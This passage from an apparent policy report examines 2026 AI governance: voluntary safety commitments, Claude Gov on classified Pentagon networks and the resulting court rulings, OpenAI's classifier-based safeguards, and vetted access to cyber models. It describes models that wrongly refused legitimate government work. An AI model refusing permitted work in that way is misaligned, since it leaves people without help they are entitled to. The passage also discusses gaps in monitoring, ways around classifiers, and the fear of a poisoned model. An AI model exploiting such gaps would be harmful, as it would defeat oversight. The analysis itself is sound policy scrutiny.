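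The Accord has no legal force. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and Crowell & Moring notes that Trump called the approach corporate "self-policing". According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the Accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. Two companies could therefore both pass their audits after very different tests.

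The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the text says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, which will consult critical infrastructure providers, among others. According to Crowell & Moring, the force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, which puts the deadline at about the start of February 2027.

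### Who decides and who checks

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether a model can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. The board and the Trust must approve the decision only if it depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models create much of the risk anyway.

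Outside checks on the policy are limited. Anthropic must commission a full external review only when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out important information. About once a year, a third party checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but this review does not cover "substantive outcomes", so the reviewer could confirm full compliance without judging whether a model was safe to sell. Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request an external review and has had to approve the reviewers.

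OpenAI itself made both the August and September findings on Astra. AISI's later tests, in which Astra took over a hardened simulated network, support the view that the model is very capable, but AISI has no say in how OpenAI classifies it. The Accord's four steps include no capability threshold, so each company still decides when a model is too dangerous to release.

Embedded evaluators could provide a stronger check. These are people from outside organisations who work inside a developer with roughly an employee's access, so they can examine its systems directly instead of relying on its reports. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting them, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. Amodei now wants the law to require them. According to Business Today, he also wants regulators to be able to stop the training or deployment of models that fail safety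 requirements. Without a power like that, an evaluator can report a serious problem but cannot make the company act.

### What breaking a promise costs

Breaking the RSP carries no fine. Employees can report suspected breaches anonymously, and Anthropic must investigate them and update the board every quarter. If a breach involves a material safety risk, the company must tell the board promptly but can choose whether to tell the public. A breach would mainly damage its reputation, which can matter to a company that competes for staff. Amodei encourages recruits to tell the firms they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes him as saying that other companies usually take more interest in a practice once a few candidates have done this.

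State law can add a financial penalty. California's SB 53 requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. GovAI notes that both laws, like the EU's AI Act, drew on the companies' own frameworks. SB 53 is relevant to AI security tools because its definition of catastrophic risk includes certain cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

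SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. Anthropic also handles its SB 53 duties in a separate compliance document, so breaking a promise in the RSP would not necessarily break California law. The $1 million penalty is also small for companies of this size.

### Copies on a customer's isolated network

The Responsible Scaling Policy does not explain what should happen to a copy of a model on a customer's isolated network. It discusses the theft of weights and says that sabotage by AI systems may one day become a concern in government settings. Its most relevant provision on customers requires the Responsible Scaling Officer to review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. The officer could use that review to insist on restrictions, but the contract, not the policy, would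 bind the customer.

The Accord's four steps do not mention such copies either. The companies promised to monitor their models during "deployment", which, taken literally, would include a model on an air-gapped server. The developer could not keep that promise there unless the customer sent it the logs.

The safeguards reported for Astra operate in ChatGPT, Codex and the API, which are all hosted services. They would not apply to a copy on an air-gapped network, and the Critical designation would not enable OpenAI to recall that copy if the model proved more dangerous than it had appeared in testing.

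### Speed and revision

Developers can adopt or tighten a commitment much faster than a legislature can pass a law. OpenAI made the designation less than a month after its first warning about Astra. A commitment can also cover dangers that arise before any customer has signed a contract. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes work on monitoring and containing models throughout training, which the company considered more urgent after the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra. Cellebrite's contracts have no equivalent because they govern what customers do with a finished product.

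Developers can loosen their commitments just as quickly. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had completed a round of safety evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and the new version of the policy extended the interval to six months. The company's reason was sensible, since rushing makes tests worse, but it was extending a deadline that it had itself missed.

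Some revisions strengthened the policy. The April change gave the Trust a stronger role in outside review, and the July version requires Anthropic to disclose when it has removed material from a public Risk Report. But the July version also lets the company limit the full, unredacted report to as few as 200 employees. Previously, all staff with regular clearance could read it.

Amodei thinks voluntary commitments are insufficient and wants legally enforceable standards for the whole frontier industry. Thezvi doubts that Anthropic's standards would be high enough even if other companies adopted them. He also argues that by building ever more powerful models while trying to set a good example, Anthropic encourages its competitors to speed up.

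## Claude on classified networks under contractual limits

By early 2026, Anthropic had for some time been supplying models to the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, for use on isolated networks. Its scaling policy doesn't cover copies on customers' isolated networks. Anthropic's terms prohibited two uses, but neither the software nor the network enforced those prohibitions. The two sides disputed the prohibitions, and the resulting lawsuits documented how the arrangement worked.

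### What Anthropic supplied

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued on 27 August, gives the fullest account of Claude's use on classified networks. US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a group of models that Anthropic makes for national security customers. Anthropic gives each model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors. Staff use the models through platforms that Anthropic's partners provide, and their requests never reach Anthropic.

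The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance, which let it support classified projects. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Anthropic was the first frontier model developer to put its models on classified government networks.

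Anthropic's terms for this work were looser than its commercial terms. By January 2026 they allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, so the military could use Claude Gov to attack computer systems as well as defend them. The terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without human involvement.

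Anthropic gave practical reasons for both limits. It thought Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons alone, given the harm a mistake could cause. On surveillance, Amodei wrote to the Pentagon that AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address.

### Three safeguards and what remained of them

Commercial Claude has three layers of protection. Anthropic had removed or weakened much of this protection on Claude Gov and could not operate what was left.

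| Safeguard | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, so it refuses some requests | The effects of training remain in the weights, but Anthropic tailored the models to national security work |
| Monitoring | Software detects harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene | Software gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the software cannot intervene |
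| Usage policy | Users agree not to use Claude for certain purposes | The policy has fewer restrictions, and Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing them |

The monitoring software on Claude Gov only keeps a record. If an analyst asked the model to help track thousands of Americans, the software might give the prompt a high score, but it could not block the answer or alert Anthropic. The record would be useful only if somebody in the department or at a partner company read it and was willing to act, and it is unclear whether anyone had that job.

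The order calls the usage policy "a purely contractual limit". The partners that provided the platforms had agreed to the policy, so if a military office broke it, Anthropic's complaint might have been against a contractor. Anthropic would also have had to learn of the breach first, and it could not directly see how the department used the model.

Training was the only safeguard that could have blocked a forbidden use on the network itself, and it was poorly suited to enforcing these two prohibitions. A surveillance programme consists of many small tasks, such as matching names across databases or summarising messages, that look the same whether the people concerned are foreign agents or ordinary Americans. The model had no information about what the results were for, and refusing all such tasks would have made it useless to an intelligence agency.

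Training also made Claude refuse other things, sometimes wrongly. In 2025 the commercial model refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix this. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports that the record in the Washington case describes refusals of government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. These refusals later mattered more in court than the monitoring software did.

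### No kill switch

Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, told the court in a declaration that the company could not access, alter or shut down a model once the model was on the Pentagon's systems, and that it could not read the department's prompts. The government offered no evidence against this. If Anthropic had ended the agreement, the copies already on the network would have kept running until somebody there removed them.

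A deployed model is static, and Anthropic cannot patch it with a small update as a software company might. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new one, and the Pentagon has to accept it as a complete replacement.

Before accepting a new model, the Pentagon and outside cloud providers run security tests and their own evaluations. They give the model prompts that imitate its intended work and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic does not run or supervise these evaluations and only responds to feedback. The Pentagon then decides whether and when to deploy the model. Anthropic could therefore influence later behaviour only by offering a different model, which the Pentagon could test for as long as it liked and then reject.

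One episode suggests that Anthropic learned only indirectly about how Claude was used. During a military operation, an Anthropic executive made a comment to a company that supplied support software to the Pentagon, and the Pentagon took this as questioning Claude's role in the operation. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), media reports that Anthropic placed in the record identified the operation as the January 2026 capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. The court record does not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's reliability or about the operation itself. Amodei later told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection, and the government identified no attempt by the company to interfere. But the comment alarmed defence officials and became one of their arguments against Anthropic.

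### The demand for "all lawful uses"

The dispute began in the autumn of 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, another Pentagon platform. The department wanted Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered his staff to put similar wording into every contract for AI services.

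Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that to get an exception, the department would have to call the company in real time and ask for authorisation. An officer would understandably dislike having to call a supplier during an operation. If the officer didn't call, nothing on the network would have stopped the model from running, and Anthropic would probably never have known.

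On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier's products on security grounds. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. The second threat shows a weakness of any contract with a government, because the government may have legal powers to override terms it has signed.

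Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He also said Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months while the Pentagon found a replacement.

The formal determinations are dated 3 March and rely on two statutes. A few days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days. So the customer, which could reach the machines, was the one that withdrew access.

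Talks had not quite ended when Anthropic received its notice on 4 March. That day, Michael e-mailed Amodei that "we are very close here" and attached what appeared to be new contract wording. Two days earlier, he had signed a memo calling the company an unacceptable threat to national security.

### The California ruling

Anthropic challenged one designation in California and the other in Washington. The designations rest on two statutes that define a supply chain risk differently. Congress passed the law at issue in California, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010 out of concern about foreign attacks on military computers. It covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it.

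Lin temporarily blocked the designation in March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims in August. She read the statute as aimed at hidden attacks, such as malicious code. Anthropic had stated its terms openly and argued for them for months, and she saw no basis for inferring that it would commit sabotage. She reasoned that if the Secretary could treat a supplier as an adversary for being stubborn about a contract, his power would have almost no limit.

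She also found that the Pentagon had misunderstood the technology. Michael had written in his four-page memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. On 17 March he told the court that this was reasonably likely. A week later he filed a second declaration that dropped the claim and discussed only the risk from new models. The government's lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was not the department's "true concern". They also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect.

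The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond first. Judge Lin pointed to the March e-mail, and to later talks about using Anthropic's new Mythos model, as signs that officials did not really regard the company as a saboteur. Her decision left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and to end its contracts with Anthropic in the ordinary way.

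### The Washington ruling

On 8 April the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend Anthropic's other designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interfering in military purchasing during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one in case No. 26-1049. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

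This case concerned 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Its wording is broader in two places that proved decisive.

| | § 3252 | § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person may do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" the system | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product |
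| Court and date | District court in California, August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, September 2026 |
| Outcome | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

The majority reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude in the ordinary sense of the word, because its training stops Claude from performing certain tasks and so changes how the product is designed and how it operates. According to RedState, Katsas added that this was more than a risk, since Anthropic's restrictions made it a "certainty".

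Anthropic objected that the words around "manipulate", such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", show that Congress meant hostile acts. The majority answered that people can manipulate things without bad intentions and that the statute concerns what a supplier does to a product, whatever its reasons. Katsas wrote that he had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". He accepted that Lin could reasonably have found no bad motive under § 3252, where the word "adversary" suggests hostility, but he held that § 4713 does not require a bad motive.

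Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes the fear, which the majority found reasonable, that Anthropic might change Claude's design so that the model would not perform security functions the department considered necessary and believed its contract allowed. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the court's conclusion that the department had "ample support" for seeing a national security risk in continued use of Claude.

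The court also accepted that no milder measure was reasonably available. The Pentagon could have reviewed Claude's uses one system at a time, but the majority thought it could choose a "clean break" to avoid the delay and expense of doing so. The court also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, and that the company's years of public advocacy had never provoked a response. Lin had reached the opposite conclusion about the Pentagon's motives a month earlier, a disagreement that the different wording of the two laws cannot explain.

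Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Courts often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list by looking at the specific items before it, so she argued that "otherwise manipulate", which follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", should cover only subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced contract restrictions the government disliked, even if the restrictions were lawful and the contractor acted in good faith. At the hearing in May, she had already said she could see no "evidence of maliciousness", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

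On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (a rehearing en banc). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as open in mid-November. The two decisions can both stand because they concern different designations, so for now Anthropic's win in California does not stop the Pentagon from removing Claude under the 2018 law.

### Did Anthropic have a veto?

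Because the classified network is isolated, Anthropic could not access it to stop Claude during an operation, and the government stopped claiming that it could. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions, but the evidence is against him if he meant that the company had this kind of control.

Isolation doesn't protect a customer from decisions the vendor makes before delivery. The government argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future model so that it failed at a task the company disapproved of. Testing reduces this danger but cannot eliminate it, because testers can try only some of the prompts that soldiers and analysts will later write. But this is a weak reason for singling out Anthropic, because testing has the same limit for every supplier's models, and the government presented no evidence that its tests were inadequate or that its audit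 of Anthropic's existing models had found anything wrong.

The Pentagon had a better case on open refusals. An analyst who urgently needs a threat assessment still lacks one if the model declines for well-meant reasons, and the customer can't remove a refusal trained into the weights. The department can report the problem and wait for the next model. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that Lin gave too little weight to this operational uncertainty. Thayer, a fellow at the America First Policy Institute, had filed a brief supporting the Pentagon in the Washington case. Lawfare, which publishes legal analysis of national security, thought early on that Claude raised some concerns about the vendor's reliability, but that the designation went beyond what the law allowed.

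The trained refusals were largely separate from the two contractual prohibitions, however. PJ Media describes refusals of ordinary intelligence work, which Anthropic wanted Claude Gov to do. The prohibitions covered surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Removing them from the contract would have left the model and its refusals unchanged, but given the Pentagon more freedom in how it used the model.

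The Pentagon's interest in a dependable tool justifies choosing another supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help with the move. It is harder to see why a disagreement about reliability required a security designation, which affects contractors as well as the department. The majority answered that the department needed to act quickly and that an ordinary termination that gave the same reasons would have harmed Anthropic's reputation just as much.

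### The risk of building in a limit

The September ruling complicates engineering restrictions on AI security tools. The majority treated a supplier's change to what its product will do as manipulation, whatever the motive. A restriction the supplier can enforce may therefore count as a supply risk to the buyer, and a more reliable restriction fits that definition more clearly.

National Law Review gives two examples from ordinary business software. A company that can cut off an online service for nonpayment could "deny" the government access to it, and a developer that can send updates could use them to "manipulate" an application. The same reasoning would apply to Cellebrite's disabling code, to the trained refusals in almost every commercial model, and probably to a licence that expires on an offline machine. OpenAI presents GPT-6 Astra's high refusal rate in cyber jailbreak tests as a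 safety feature, but on the majority's reading, the training behind it manipulates the product just as Anthropic's training does.

Such features remain legal. The law concerns federal purchasing, and an agency can use it only after finding that there is a significant risk, that national security needs protecting and that no milder measure is reasonable. Officials have rarely used these powers. Early in the dispute, Lawfare knew of only one publicly reported case under either statute, from September 2025. A vendor faces little risk from the ruling while its government customer accepts a restriction. If the two disagree, however, the government can treat a feature it knew about from the start as a security risk.

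Anthropic told the California court that if all the government's measures took effect, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related customers, and its total revenue for 2026 would fall by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation. One partner that had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The D.C. Circuit gave the harm less weight, noting reports that investors had valued Anthropic at over $900 billion since the exclusion.

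Private companies can also be affected, because a standard clause in federal contracts bars contractors from using an excluded product "as part of the performance of the contract". According to National Law Review, it is unclear whether this covers an accounting system that runs on Claude or another company's tool with Claude embedded in it, and some contractors may remove all Anthropic products to be safe. A power company that supplies a military base could lose its AI security tool this way, even if it did not object to the tool's restrictions.

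A vendor might respond by putting its limits only in the contract, where they don't affect how the product works. Claude Gov's two prohibitions were contractual limits of this sort, and Anthropic still ran into trouble. Contract terms alone would also do little to stop misuse of an AI security tool on an isolated network.

Alternatively, the vendor could build in the restriction and give the customer the means to lift it. For example, the Pentagon could inspect a list of blocked tasks and unblock one during an emergency without contacting the vendor. This would address most of the concern about reliability. The restriction could still stop a junior employee or an intruder, but it would not restrain the department's leadership.

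A third option is to agree on the details of an enforceable limit before delivery, including who can lift it and how quickly. A buyer that has signed such terms would find it harder to call the limit a hidden danger. But the Pentagon accepted Anthropic's restrictions for about two years, and praised Claude's performance during that time, before demanding that Anthropic remove them.

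## OpenAI's cloud-only agreement with the Pentagon

OpenAI signed a Pentagon deal for classified networks on 27 February 2026, hours after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Decoder's *OpenAI signs Pentagon deal for classified AI networks*, citing the New York Times, reports that Sam Altman accepted use for all legal purposes, which Anthropic had refused, but negotiated the right to build technical safeguards into OpenAI's systems. OpenAI planned to keep running these checks itself inside the classified network, whereas Anthropic had handed over its models and relied on a usage policy.

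OpenAI described the deal the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which lists three "red lines", none of which concerns hacking: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons systems, and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as social credit scores. The agreement is separate from the custom ChatGPT that OpenAI had announced earlier that month for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform. The company added new contract wording on 2 March.

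### How the safeguards are meant to work

OpenAI says it will provide its models only through the cloud and will not put them on edge devices (computers in the field, such as one aboard a drone). It also says it will not supply models without safety training, and that it runs the "safety stack", the programs around the model that check how people use it.

In a typical system of this kind, an analyst's request goes first to software the vendor runs, where a classifier scores it. If the score is acceptable, the request goes to the main model, and a second check can score the answer before the analyst sees it. The software can refuse at either point and can log what happened. The analyst has no other route to the model and no copy of the weights to run elsewhere.

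The scoring software on Claude Gov could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see its scores. OpenAI's classifiers would fix both problems if they work as the company describes. They are also easier to change than trained behaviour, because a vendor can replace a classifier without changing the main model.

### What this requires on a classified cloud

OpenAI's staff can do all this from their own offices on the ordinary internet, but they can't access the Pentagon's classified clouds that way. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), these networks are Impact Level 6, for secret data, and Impact Level 7, a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems. To run safeguards there, a vendor needs people with security clearances who can work inside the network.

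It also needs a way to bring updates in. A new classifier built outside the network has to pass through an inspected transfer that the government controls, and the government could delay or reject it. Until the new version arrives, the old one keeps missing whatever it missed before.

Reading the logs also requires permission. Requests about classified work are themselves classified, so anyone reading them needs both a clearance and a need to know. Even a cleared researcher who found a breach might not be allowed to describe it to OpenAI executives who lack clearances.

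Some of the evidence on these points comes from a freedom of information lawsuit. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents, including an OpenAI amendment dated 27 February.

| What the method needs | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| Models only in the cloud | OpenAI's statement. The contract passages it quotes do not mention this |
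| Cleared engineers on site | OpenAI's statement, and a clause in the amendment about engineers working within the military |
| Cleared safety researchers "in the loop" | OpenAI's statement, which does not specify what they can see or stop |
| Classifiers that OpenAI runs and updates | OpenAI's statement, with no contract wording and no account of how updates get in |
| Access to logs | No direct statement. OpenAI says it can "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, which would be hard without logs |

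Of these points, only the one about the engineers is supported by a contract document that outsiders have seen. Under the amendment, their job is to help government employees install and use the system, not mainly to police the customer. The military can send them to combatant commands, the headquarters that run its operations. The government blacked out the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section, which may settle some of the other points.

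OpenAI's announcement also doesn't specify whether the system would fail open or fail closed if a classifier stopped working. Commanders would dislike it failing closed in the middle of an operation. The announcement includes no test results for the classifiers, which may not have been running on the classified network at the time. Soon after the signing, thezvi wrote in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that OpenAI's models were not yet ready there.

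### What the contract allows

The published wording lets the Pentagon use the system for "all lawful purposes", subject to operational requirements and established safety protocols. The restrictions that follow are narrower than OpenAI's red lines.

OpenAI's red line on weapons is "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems". Under the contract, the system will not "independently direct" such weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause does not prohibit the use where no rule requires human control. The main policy, Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves the department considerable discretion. US law does not ban lethal autonomous weapons in warfare, as Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out in a July letter to Hegseth.

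On surveillance, the original text prohibited only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Under the stronger March amendment, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". This ban also covers personal data that the government buys from commercial brokers, which was a gap in the first version. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services.

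But the amendment covers intentional surveillance and "deliberate" tracking. Intelligence agencies also collect information about Americans incidentally, while watching someone else, and an analyst who searched it could argue that the surveillance was never deliberate. Warren asked Hegseth whether the contracts allow incidental surveillance.

OpenAI says the contract refers to surveillance and weapons laws "as they exist today", so a later change in the law would not loosen the limits. This protection would be valuable because a government can change its own policies, but the published passages only partly support OpenAI's claim. They cite Directive 3000.09 by its date, January 2023, which suggests a fixed version. Elsewhere they refer to "applicable law" and "Department policy" without a date, and a court could easily read those words to mean the rules in force when the Pentagon uses the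 system. An unpublished clause may settle the question.

OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms, as with any contract. It would first have to learn of the breach, possibly from logs it could not show to a judge in open court. It would then have to end its contract with a customer that had just labelled a competitor a supply chain risk. OpenAI has not said whether its staff could also shut down the model on the classified network. They might be able to, since they run the software in front of the model, but the government decides who can enter the network.

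### Does this protect the red lines better than a usage policy?

OpenAI claims that its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. It argues that other developers had reduced their technical safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies. The comparison is fair as far as the design goes, because a classifier can refuse a request whether or not the user is honest, and a cleared employee who can read the logs might notice a pattern of misuse that Anthropic would never have seen.

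OpenAI's argument about weapons is weaker. It says its cloud deployment cannot power fully autonomous weapons because such weapons would need a model on the device. This is persuasive for a drone that has to keep flying after it loses its radio link, but a model in a data centre could still choose targets and pass the list on. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Anthropic's model for "target identification" in Iran, which does not require a model aboard any weapon.

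Classifiers are also bad at determining whether an operation is lawful. Suppose an analyst uploads a file of phone locations and asks which phones visited a certain address. Whether this is lawful depends on who owns the phones, how the government got the file and what authority the analyst is working under, and the request may not include any of this. A classifier could catch someone who openly asks for a list of American protesters, but in less obvious cases it would need reliable information about the mission, which only the customer can supply.

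Relying on the law is also a problem because the government and the company may disagree about what it permits. Tech Policy Press argues that OpenAI treats legal compliance as a sufficient safeguard, while the Pentagon's insistence on "any lawful purpose" implies that it considers some domestic mass surveillance legal. The March wording partly addresses this objection by explicitly mentioning domestic surveillance.

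Outsiders cannot check much of this, since neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon has published the full contract. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that a company has a conflict of interest when it reports on the risks of its own products. She was talking about the risk forecasts the contracts require from developers, but the same conflict arises when OpenAI is the only party outside the government that can say whether its classifiers work.

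For AI security tools, OpenAI's discretion over the safety stack matters more than the red lines, because nothing in the published terms forbids a lawful offensive cyber operation. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* reports that the Pentagon's cyberwarfare branch already had an active $3.5 million contract with OpenAI when the company announced the March amendment. Any limit on what such users could do with a classified OpenAI model would have to come from safeguards that OpenAI chose to apply.

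### Pressure to refuse less

A vendor can loosen a classifier as well as tighten it, and the Pentagon has shown that it wants fewer refusals. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that one of the released contract documents includes a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document that both sides signed on 6 February indicates that OpenAI had agreed to a version of that contract.

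OpenAI denies that it accepted the clause. Its spokesperson said the document was an earlier draft and that the Pentagon removed the wording after the company rejected it. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the released documents is marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that this one was the signed version, then retracted that hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. The final text is still in dispute, but even by OpenAI's account the Pentagon asked for the change. If OpenAI did refuse, that is some evidence that the company can resist such requests.

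In October 2026, the Pentagon issued guidance on buying "unbiased" AI, which gave it another way to pressure suppliers. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*, officials may ask a supplier about its safeguards and content moderation, and the supplier has 15 business days to respond to a notice about an output that seems to break the rules. The rules cover accuracy and ideological neutrality, not refusals of military work in general, but an official who thought a refusal was ideological could now turn it into a contract dispute.

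### Google and the May agreements

Google reached a classified agreement in late April that gives the Pentagon more control than OpenAI's does. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's "full discretion" over its safeguards with Google's promise to adjust its safety settings when the government asks. CGTN (2026) adds that Google's contract says the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions. Both accounts of Google's terms rely on reporting by The Information, a technology news site. Google's filters may be as good as OpenAI's, but under these terms the Pentagon's leadership could have them loosened.

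On 1 May the Pentagon announced classified agreements with SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* permits "lawful operational use" on Impact Level 6 and 7 networks and gives no safeguard terms. Breaking Defense reported that some of the companies were still finalising their contracts. Warren asked Hegseth whether all eight had the same terms, and whether OpenAI's terms had changed since February. The documents The Intercept obtained contain no "System Oversight" section for Google or xAI, but the publication was still waiting for the documents on their classified deployments.

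Having several suppliers weakens the limits that any one of them sets, because an officer whose request OpenAI's classifier refuses may be able to try another company's model. Buying from several is still sensible. Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic, said it would be irresponsible to rely on a single partner.

A customer may also be able to use the same model through another provider. TechRadar reports that, according to OpenAI employees, the Pentagon used OpenAI's technology through Microsoft's Azure cloud while OpenAI still banned military use, because OpenAI's policy did not cover Microsoft's service. The May announcement does not specify which models Microsoft will supply.

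OpenAI's public position has changed little since March. In July it published principles for national security work that restate the three restrictions and apply to its existing Pentagon contracts. They also describe the company as "not a government oversight body", although OpenAI says it can independently verify how the military uses its model. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still reported the same restrictions in late November.

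### Sites with no outside link

A classified cloud is cut off from the internet, but it is a large network with its own data centres. OpenAI's checks can work there because the model, the classifiers and the cleared staff are all inside it. But engineers at a single isolated site, such as a power company's air-gapped control network, cannot use a hosted model. A plant that normally allows a connection may also cut every link during an attack, and it would then lose a cloud-only security tool when it needed one.

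The vendor could install the model and its classifiers on a server at the plant. The classifiers would still block some requests, but the plant's administrators would control the server and might be able to bypass the classifiers, and the vendor could no longer see the logs. Posting a vendor engineer at the site could help, but a regional water company, unlike the Pentagon, is too small a customer to justify that.

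OpenAI avoids these problems in its Pentagon agreement by not putting models on devices in the field. As a result, a site that has to keep working without an outside connection has no model to restrict.

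## Identity checks for access to cyber models

A vendor that hosts a model can give each customer a different version of it, or the same version with different safeguards. Outside classified networks, OpenAI and Anthropic do this to reserve the most dangerous hacking abilities for people they have vetted. OpenAI's programme, first called Trusted Access for Cyber, is now called Daybreak. Anthropic's began in April 2026 as Project Glasswing, which in October became part of its Cyber Verification Program. People without approval can still use most of the companies' models, but more of their security work is refused or blocked.

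### From a partner list to open applications

On 7 April, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview to eleven large organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, with no plan for a general release (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). In June it added about 150 organisations, including power and water companies (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic estimated that for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, so small-town water departments were unlikely to be among them.

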